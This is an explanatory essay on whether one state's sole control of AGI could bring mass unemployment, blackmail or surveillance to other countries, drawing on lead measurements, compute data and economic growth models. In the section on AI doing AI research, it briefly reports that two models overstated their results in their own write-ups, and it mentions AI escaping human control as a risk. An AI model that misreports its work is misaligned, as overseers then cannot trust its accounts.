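# Mass unemployment, blackmail and surveillance if one state alone controls AGI: the arguments and the evidence

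## The claim, its terms and the countries it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers, think tanks and governments worry about what would happen to other countries if one state, usually assumed to be the United States or China, alone controlled it. People in those countries might lose their jobs to cheaper AI systems owned abroad. The state with AGI might blackmail their governments by threatening to attack or to withhold AI they had come to depend on. It might also spy on their citizens, since AGI could read and sort far more intercepted messages and images than human analysts can.

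Each of these harms can also occur in some form without a foreign monopoly on AGI. A country's own firms can automate its jobs, and its own government can spy on its people. So the claim depends on what control by one foreign state adds.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, makes a broad version of the argument in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. He warns that whoever controls the first AI far beyond human level may gain enough power to stop others from building one, and calls this a major threat to states' sovereignty. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institutes RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, describes a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access and on what terms.

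Canada's government has taken this possibility seriously enough to examine it at a workshop. In March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the event in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. In one scenario, "Hyperpower", a single company or government had the only controllable superhuman AI, and the main danger was global tyranny. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote up the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*, deliberately chose extreme cases, so the scenario is not an official forecast. They think it very unlikely that humans could control such a system if it came soon.

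### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ. The charter of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Negele and colleagues point out that this arguably includes most physical labour. Their own definition covers only economically useful cognitive work.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their score gives 10 percent weight to each of ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and 100 percent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent overall and zero on storing long-term memories. The paper states that the score does not directly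 predict automation.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has defined AGI in levels rather than by a single threshold. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats half of the people skilled at a task, an "expert" one beats 90 percent of them, and a superintelligent one beats everybody. A later DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The choice of comparison group matters because a system could outdo most of that sample at reasoning and still be a poor substitute for an accountant.

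People disagree about whether AGI already exists because so many thresholds are in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that it had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Some academics disagreed, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. The computer scientist Toby Walsh was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Chen, Belkin and colleagues had already answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in the journal *Nature* in February 2026.

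Researchers have no generally accepted test to decide between them, and neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a threshold, as the AGI Society notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Benchmark results can also be hard to interpret. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisation behind the benchmark cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the same pattern goes back to 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model, and people largely agreed on what the model did but argued about whether it counted as AGI.

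For a country without AGI, the specific tasks a system can do matter more than whether it is called AGI. Mass unemployment would require a system close to OpenAI's definition. Mass surveillance would require only a system that reads text and video cheaply and accurately, which falls short of every definition above. The most drastic military threats depend on automated science and weapons design. Negele and colleagues suggest that AI may master research before ordinary office work, because research offers clearer goals and feedback to train on. If they are right, a government could face new kinds of threat while most of its citizens still had jobs.

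### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some authors expect AGI to be a brief stage on the way there, because once one system can do AI research as well as the best human researchers, its owner can run many copies at once. Bengio speaks of the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers, and reports that some experts expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years. For the same reason, in Ottawa, Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their most extreme scenarios around superintelligence rather than AGI.

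A state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough for it to dominate all others and stay dominant. Bengio fears this outcome if no countervailing power exists to prevent it. The Ottawa scenarios go further and assume that whoever controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over everyone who does not. Because this is an assumption of the exercise, it is not evidence that a real lead would bring such power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, is much more cautious, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military strength at a reasonable cost, and that it might sometimes fail to do so.

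A state can do lesser harms, such as cutting off a foreign customer or tapping a cable, without dominating the world. But if it had a decisive strategic advantage, the country it harmed could no longer hope to catch up, find other suppliers or wait for a friendlier government in the leading state.

### What it means for a state to control AGI

Private companies build the most advanced AI. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. A state can still control AGI if its laws or police can reach the company, the trained model and the computers that run it. It can then demand the company's help, forbid it to serve foreign customers or, as a last resort, take over the system.

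Even the United States has not settled how far this control goes in practice. Segal describes a quarrel in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. Foreign governments can be reassured that a company resisted its own government over two of the uses that foreigners have most reason to fear, or alarmed that the government was willing to penalize it for resisting.

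Companies can also do harm on their own. Segal thinks they could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A hospital abroad that lost its software would be affected in much the same way whoever gave the order, but its government would need to know whether to bargain with a head of state or a chief executive. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide "Hyperpower" into American and Chinese versions, and then into government and company control. They suspect the distinction between government and company control would not last, since whoever held the first superintelligence would probably end up controlling both the government and the AI companies.

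Control is also different from exclusive use. If Brockman is right, the United States had AGI under its jurisdiction in September 2026, and OpenAI was about to offer it to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. A country whose citizens can pay to use AGI is much better off than a country without access, but only while that access lasts.

### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads in AI and China is second, but analysts disagree about the size of the gap. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, though the three companies he names as the largest engines of innovation, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are all American. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, but those figures are now a year and a half old. Europe is well behind. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues estimated that its AI companies were 6 to 12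 months behind the frontier and that its share of AI computing infrastructure was 5 percent. The United States and China may also have different goals. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but does not think it guides Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and is not certain that it ever will. The United States is therefore closer to a monopoly on AGI than China is, although China's neighbours have good reason to consider a Chinese one.

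### Four kinds of country without AGI

Countries differ greatly in what they could do to a leading state that mistreated them, so "the rest of the world" is too coarse a category.

A nuclear-armed rival, such as China if the United States leads in AGI, can retaliate catastrophically against an attack, as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. The threat of retaliation protects the rival from invasion much better than it protects its office workers from losing their jobs to AGI.

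Some allies hold a chokepoint, meaning a step in the supply chain that few control and others cannot do without. The Netherlands is the standard example, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Such an ally can threaten to stop deliveries. Negele and colleagues judge, however, that Europe's main levers give it limited influence.

An ally that controls no supply chokepoint, such as Portugal, has to rely on treaties, goodwill and the value of its market, most of which it shares with the rest of the European Union. A poor country that buys most of its technology, such as Malawi, has even less to bargain with. But it may also have fewer office jobs to lose, and foreign intelligence services may be less interested in it, so a country with less bargaining power is not necessarily more exposed to unemployment or surveillance.

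Much of the policy debate concerns middle powers, countries with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Not all of them fit one of the four kinds of country. India has nuclear weapons but is not a rival of the United States. The United Arab Emirates has money to invest, and its state-backed fund MGX is one of the main funders of Stargate, the American data-centre project. A country's kind also depends on which state leads. If China alone had AGI, the United States would be the nuclear-armed rival, and the Netherlands would be the ally of a rival.

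### Five premises and a comparison

The arguments about jobs, blackmail and surveillance share a common form:

1. One state gets AGI and no other does.
2. Its lead lasts long enough to matter.
3. AGI gives that state, or its firms, the capability to cause the particular harm.
4. The state or its firms act in the way that causes it.
5. The target country cannot protect itself.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). The first premise may be hard to check. CNAS describes a phase in which one superpower has AGI and the other does not, but adds that AGI might arrive too gradually, or too far out of sight, for anyone to tell when that phase had begun.

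The three arguments depend on the premises to different degrees. Firms can cause mass unemployment without anyone intending it, by selling a cheap service, but they would need years to win over foreign customers, so the lead has to last. Blackmail can work within weeks, but a government has to make a demand and the other side has to believe the threat. Surveillance requires only a secret decision by an intelligence agency, and the target may never learn of it. The four kinds of country differ most on the last premise, because a nuclear arsenal or a factory that makes chipmaking machines is mainly a means of protection.

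Even if all five premises hold, the harm might have happened without single-state control. One way to check is to ask what would change if the non-leading country had AGI too. Suppose an American system puts bookkeepers in Lisbon out of work. A Portuguese system could do the same, but the profits would then arise in Portugal, where the government could tax them to support the bookkeepers. So single-state control does not explain the lost jobs, though it may explain why nobody can pay to support the bookkeepers who lost them.

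Whether having its own AGI would protect a country depends on the harm. A threat to withhold AI has no force against a country that has its own. A military threat might turn into a stand-off, which is not obviously safe because the Ottawa scenario with two or more superintelligences carries a heightened risk of catastrophic war. A country's own AGI might help keep foreign spies out, but it might also give the country's own government the same surveillance tools.

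In an intermediate case, a country owns no AGI but has access that nobody can withdraw. That would remove the threat of a cut-off as fully as ownership would, but it would do little for Portugal's tax revenue.

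## Could one state hold AGI alone, and would its lead last?

The arguments about jobs, blackmail and surveillance all assume that one state alone has AGI and that its lead lasts. Nobody can measure a lead in AGI while people still dispute whether AGI exists. But several organisations measure the lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and in recent years it has usually been well under a year. A state could threaten another government in that time, but it could hardly take over the other country's service industries.

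### How far behind the others are

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that, by this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. These figures go up to about the end of 2025.

Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. These estimates are rough, and the range of uncertainty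 for Kimi K2.6 extends above GPT-5.5's central score. For a country with no AI laboratory of its own, the lag of open-weight models matters more than the lag of Chinese models, because the country can run an open-weight model on its own computers without anyone's permission.

Other sources, including Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that China's gap with the US nearly disappeared during 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper, put it at about 3 percent.

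The measures disagree partly because they use different tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by then. CAISI (2026) judged the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own published results put it about two months behind. On the mathematics test OTIS-AIME-2025, DeepSeek V4 solved 97 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished CAISI test that requires rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The mathematics test can hardly separate two models that have both almost mastered it, and developers cannot train on the unpublished questions. CAISI also committed to its tests before it knew the results, though it is an agency of the leading state.

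The apparent gap between two models also depends on how it is measured. CAISI models the probability that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The mathematics results alone would have suggested that the two models were nearly equal.

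The gap also varies by field. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models ran their own code on the target, the most severe kind of break-in, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A rival could therefore be months behind overall and still completely lack a particular dangerous ability.

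The gap has widened again in the newest figures. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that on 8 December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, a gap of 18 points compared with 4 in January. Some of the increase comes from a change in the index, which now gives 60 percent of its weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent, with some overlap, to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

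So the United States leads by months rather than years, and in late 2026 its lead is growing. The lead could be larger than these figures imply, because outsiders mostly test released models, and a laboratory can use a better one internally for some time before releasing it.

### Computing power

A country needs chips to train AI and more chips to run it. If two states had equally good AGI but one had ten times the computing power, that state could run about ten times as many digital workers. So one state could have most of the world's AGI labour even if the first premise, that only one state has AGI, were false.

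The American advantage in computing power is larger than the advantage in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Huxiu reports an estimate that DeepSeek has less than a thirty-sixth of the computing power available to its American competition.

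Chinese companies had partly avoided US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train on their models' answers. Both measures target methods that Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the measures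 are already delaying GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI.

But earlier controls did not stop China from catching up. According to the German broadcaster DW, China went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind while it lacked the best chips, by concentrating on dozens of "good enough" open models. It is too early to know whether the November 2026 rule will work better. Moonshot's forecast is about a complete loss of access, and the company has an interest in making the rule look harmful or futile, depending on whom it wants to persuade.

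### AI research done by AI

A seven-month lead would matter much more if progress sped up. If the follower always reached the leader's level seven months later, the difference in their abilities at any given moment would grow as the pace increased.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of software task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. Models reached about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a follower seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a quarter as long, and a follower 14 months behind can handle tasks about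 a fifteenth as long.

The leading state could get too far ahead for others to catch up if its AI did the research that produces better AI. METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, which make up much of the daily work in an AI laboratory. According to the laboratories' own figures, reported by Huxiu, Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 percent, and the average OpenAI researcher runs AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day, up from half a day.

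Inventing a new method is harder than running experiments, however. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one that humans had recently invented and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. The two studies are compatible, because AI can now do much of the work in a research project while humans still supply at least some of the ideas that make the work worthwhile.

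Even a state that fully automated AI research would have to advance faster than its ideas spread to rivals. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, makes a rough calculation of how fast its lead would grow. AI software currently improves at a rate equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, a growth rate of ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.4 per year. Earlier work estimated that automated research would make this three to six times as fast, and Sytsma uses four. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after rivals have copied what they can. The lead would then grow at a rate of 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or roughly 0.5 per year, and would double in about 16 months. If rivals copied everything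 within weeks, the leader would keep almost none of the extra speed and its lead would barely grow.

### Copying, distillation, espionage and open release

Rivals can learn a lot just from knowing that something works, Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more time to think. Davidson says the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek soon copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model.

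In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer only needs a customer's access to the stronger model, so any company that sells its AI abroad exposes it to imitation. Companies can block suspicious accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic now try to do, but a company with millions of customers can hardly ensure that none of its model's answers end up in a training set.

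A spy who stole the file containing a model's parameters would have the complete model without needing to understand how it was made. A CNAS study of AGI and the superpowers, written from an American point of view, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. China presumably has reason to do the same. But the thief would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale, so theft would close the gap in quality but not in computing power.

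Releasing a model openly makes it available to everyone, including countries that could neither copy nor steal it. Nobody can withdraw the parameters once people have downloaded them. The leading state can forbid its own companies to publish, but it has no such power over the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, which benefit from having users worldwide. An open AGI model released four months after the leader's would still end the monopoly if any other country had enough hardware to run it.

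Because of these channels, the leading state must choose between selling AGI and keeping it secret. A secret system is harder to copy, but it earns no money abroad and puts no foreigners out of work. The argument about unemployment therefore depends on the state selling AGI widely, which makes a monopoly difficult to keep. A government that used AGI only for weapons research or intelligence could hide it much better, so its lead might last longer.

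### The frontier premium

How much a lead matters to everyone else also depends on what alternatives they have. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. They describe four possible worlds for middle powers, based on this premium and the speed of AI progress.

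"Chokepoint World", with fast progress and a large premium, is the scenario closest to a monopoly on AGI. It requires that large amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, that laboratories prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and that the United States keep its lead in chips. The American government would then have the ability and the motive to restrict the best systems, as it briefly did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The new chip rule and the measures against distillation bring the world closer to this scenario.

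The other three worlds are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Where the premium is small, a country can download or buy a system almost as good as the best, and its main problem is putting it to use, which it must do quickly if progress is fast. Where the premium is large but progress is slow, a country shut out of the best systems has more time to catch up or bargain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the two variables are linked, because enormous computing power could bring both fast progress and a large premium. The world could also move from one scenario to another.

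The premium depends on price as well as quality, and prices have recently moved in favour of the United States. In the spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08. A country that counts on cheap alternatives may sometimes get a worse model at a higher price.

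For many purposes, even a large lead may bring only a small advantage. A tax office that needs to sort letters gains little from a model that can also prove theorems. The advantage will be largest in areas such as hacking or finance, where a slightly better system beats a slightly worse one.

### Could a leader outgrow the rest of the world?

In a Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether a country's lead in AI capability could become an economic lead so large that it ended up with nearly all the world's output. He calls his conclusions speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

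In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which are additional workers, which produce more output. Growth would then become faster as the economy became larger. He illustrates this with the equation

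Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy eight times as large grows eight times as fast. With k = 0.0025 and starting outputs of 8 and 1, the larger economy grows by 2 percent a year at first and the smaller one by 0.25 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
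|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 13 |
| 40 | 40 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 45 | 80 | 1.13 | 71 |
| 49 | 400 | 1.14 | 351 |

After 40 years the larger economy has 97 percent of the combined output, although nobody has attacked or robbed the smaller one. The equation gives infinite output in year 50, so it cannot hold forever. Real growth would slow when it reached the limits of technology or resources. The argument only requires growth to become very fast before then, with output doubling at least every couple of years.

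Trade is a serious problem for this argument. Countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If it cut itself off and the other 75 percent kept trading, then under the same equation the rest of the world would grow three times as fast as the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar change would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than 50 percent.

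No country can make everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a leader could accept a loss for a time. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. He assumes that every country loses the same share, which favors the leader if others control supplies it can't easily replace. Davidson adds that the leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade agreement that preserved its advantage.

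He finds diffusion, the spread of technology to others, the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technologies, whereas followers can copy them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AGI might even encourage diffusion, because it would supply cheap thinking, which is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and manual labor, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build better robots with German machines, and both those robots and the next generation they helped to build would be in Germany. The German factory might keep most of the profit if several American companies competed to sell the AI, but a single seller could charge monopoly prices and keep most of it. In its newsletter, Forethought applies the same reasoning to middle powers and concludes that they could get much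 of the gain, provided they have secure access to frontier AI.

To meet Davidson's final condition, a country or bloc would need to produce more than half of world output, give up some income in the short run, and stop its own companies from selling technology that others could copy. He thinks the United States and its allies might pull ahead of authoritarian countries this way, or a small group might do so after seizing power in the United States. China could lead a similar bloc. The leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by taking most of the energy and materials in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

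Davidson points out that an ally inside such a bloc could still be left behind. If 51 of 100 equal members can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this. Allies such as Portugal or South Korea would have to rely on one of the two.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Sytsma offers a more detailed model, with a leader and a follower and no requirement that either have half of world output. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens through its own effects until the follower cannot restore the balance with any policy open to it. The model describes the difference between the two sides by several gaps, all measured in logarithms. The technology gap Δx is the difference in the quality of AI, the deployment gap Δz the difference in how widely the economy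 uses it, and the hardware gap Δh the difference in the physical capacity to run it. Together with the gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines, they determine the income gap Δy. The three main gaps change over time as follows:

- rate of change of Δx = φ + λxΔx + βΔz
- rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)⁺
- rate of change of Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months. The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and catches up. The other terms connect the gaps. Makers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used (β), better AI attracts more users (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The term with τ slows deployment when the leader runs short of hardware, and is otherwise zero. During a shortage, only the AI that the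 hardware can run contributes to learning.

The lead can reinforce itself in three ways. If λx is positive, better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, a "development flywheel" can still work when hardware is plentiful and βρ is greater than λxλz. In one of his examples, the technology and deployment gaps both shrink quickly on their own (λx = λz = −0.2), but the connections between them are very strong (β = ρ = 0.9). The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is 0.04. In another, AI progress stalls and the connections are weak, at 0.05 and 0.1. The lead disappears because βρ is 0.005 and λxλz is 0.0625. When hardware is scarce, the lead can grow through a reinvestment loop, in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more use of AI, and use improves the AI and raises income again.

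Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result for the shortest and longest head starts. "Fast" and "slow" refer to how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
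|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |

A longer head start makes the result more extreme, but the gap still closes in about one run in five. For the runs in the middle column, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

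These percentages depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. He let λx vary between −0.3 and 0.5, so about 62 percent of the draws contained an intelligence explosion from the outset, which is enough to widen a gap in his model. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, 80 came from the reinvestment loop and 2 from the flywheel. Roughly 1,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had no intelligence explosion, and only 82 of those, about one in 18, ended with a hundredfold gap. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI research can speed itself up faster than rivals can copy it, and the evidence from METR and Epoch AI on that question is divided.

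Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader had five times its income. The most effective policy was to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and hardware construction together. At medium strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2 percent of the cases with one. Acting earlier helped in both kinds of case. But a follower needs considerable power over the leader's suppliers to attempt this. Most countries could not begin such a policy, though the Netherlands could contribute to one against either superpower.

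The model makes the strong assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Effective labour is H + ηA, where H is the number of people, A is the number of AI workers, and η is the productivity of one AI worker relative to one person, which ranges from 1 to 16. The thousandth AI worker adds as much labour as the first. In an economy where some tasks still require people, a company with unlimited AI architects would have to wait for its bricklayers, and each additional architect would be worth less. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible without perfect substitution, although its timing and form would probably change. He also keeps the follower's rate of catching up constant. If followers tried harder as the gap grew, fewer leads would keep growing, and those that did would eventually level off at a very large but finite size.

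Another simulation study from RAND gives a more modest estimate, in which an economy that embraced AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If two countries started level and one kept that advantage for 20 years, it would end up about twice as rich as the other. A hundredfold gap over the same period would require an advantage of about 26 percentage points every year. Being half as rich as the leader would be painful for a country used to equality, but many countries already live with much larger gaps and still govern themselves.

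### From capability to power

Sytsma does not say that a decisive economic advantage would let the leader force others to obey. CNAS points out that a state must still turn AGI into wealth or military strength, which casts doubt on the economic lead itself. An AI that could design an excellent fighter aircraft would not strengthen an air force until somebody had built the aircraft and trained people to maintain it, and an older design might still be better value.

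CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, AI that escapes human control, and political effects at home and abroad. These can reduce a state's power as well as increase it. A government that automated its economy quickly might face unrest among its own unemployed before it could put pressure on other countries. The first state to deploy AGI would also be the first to suffer if the system did not behave as its makers intended.

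This argument is strongest against claims of sudden and general dominance. Factories, power stations and armies take years to change even with perfect plans, so other countries would have time to respond. But a state can do harm without general dominance, and some uses of AGI require very little physical change. An intelligence agency that already stores more foreign messages than its staff can read would only have to connect the AI to its archive.

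## How AGI held abroad could put a country's workers out of work

Mass unemployment has no official threshold, but a workable definition is that at least a fifth of people who want paid work cannot find it for several years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of unemployment rates of up to 20 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

AI could also do milder damage than mass unemployment. Wages could fall while everyone keeps a job. Firms could stop hiring, which hurts school-leavers more than people already in work. Layoffs could be temporary if new jobs appear within a year or two. Workers' share of national income could also fall without making them poorer. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10 percent increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35 percent and output by about 1.4 percent,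 so labour's share of output falls by about 1 percent.

Falling wages lead to unemployment when they reach a floor, such as a legal minimum wage or the reservation wage, the lowest pay people will accept given the benefits and time they would give up. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country that imports AI and has such a floor. Wages above the floor can fall until everyone has work, but once they reach it, further automation can leave people without paid hours. The same shock could therefore put more people out of work in Portugal, which has unemployment benefits and a minimum wage, and mostly reduce earnings in Malawi, where few people can afford not to work.

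### The import route and the competition route

AGI controlled by another country could put people out of work in two ways. One is the import route, in which an accounting firm in Lisbon, for example, rents AGI from an American company, keeps its customers and dismisses most of its accountants. The other is the competition route, in which the United States does not let the Lisbon firm use AGI. American accounting firms that have it then offer the same service at half the price, and the Lisbon firm goes out of business.

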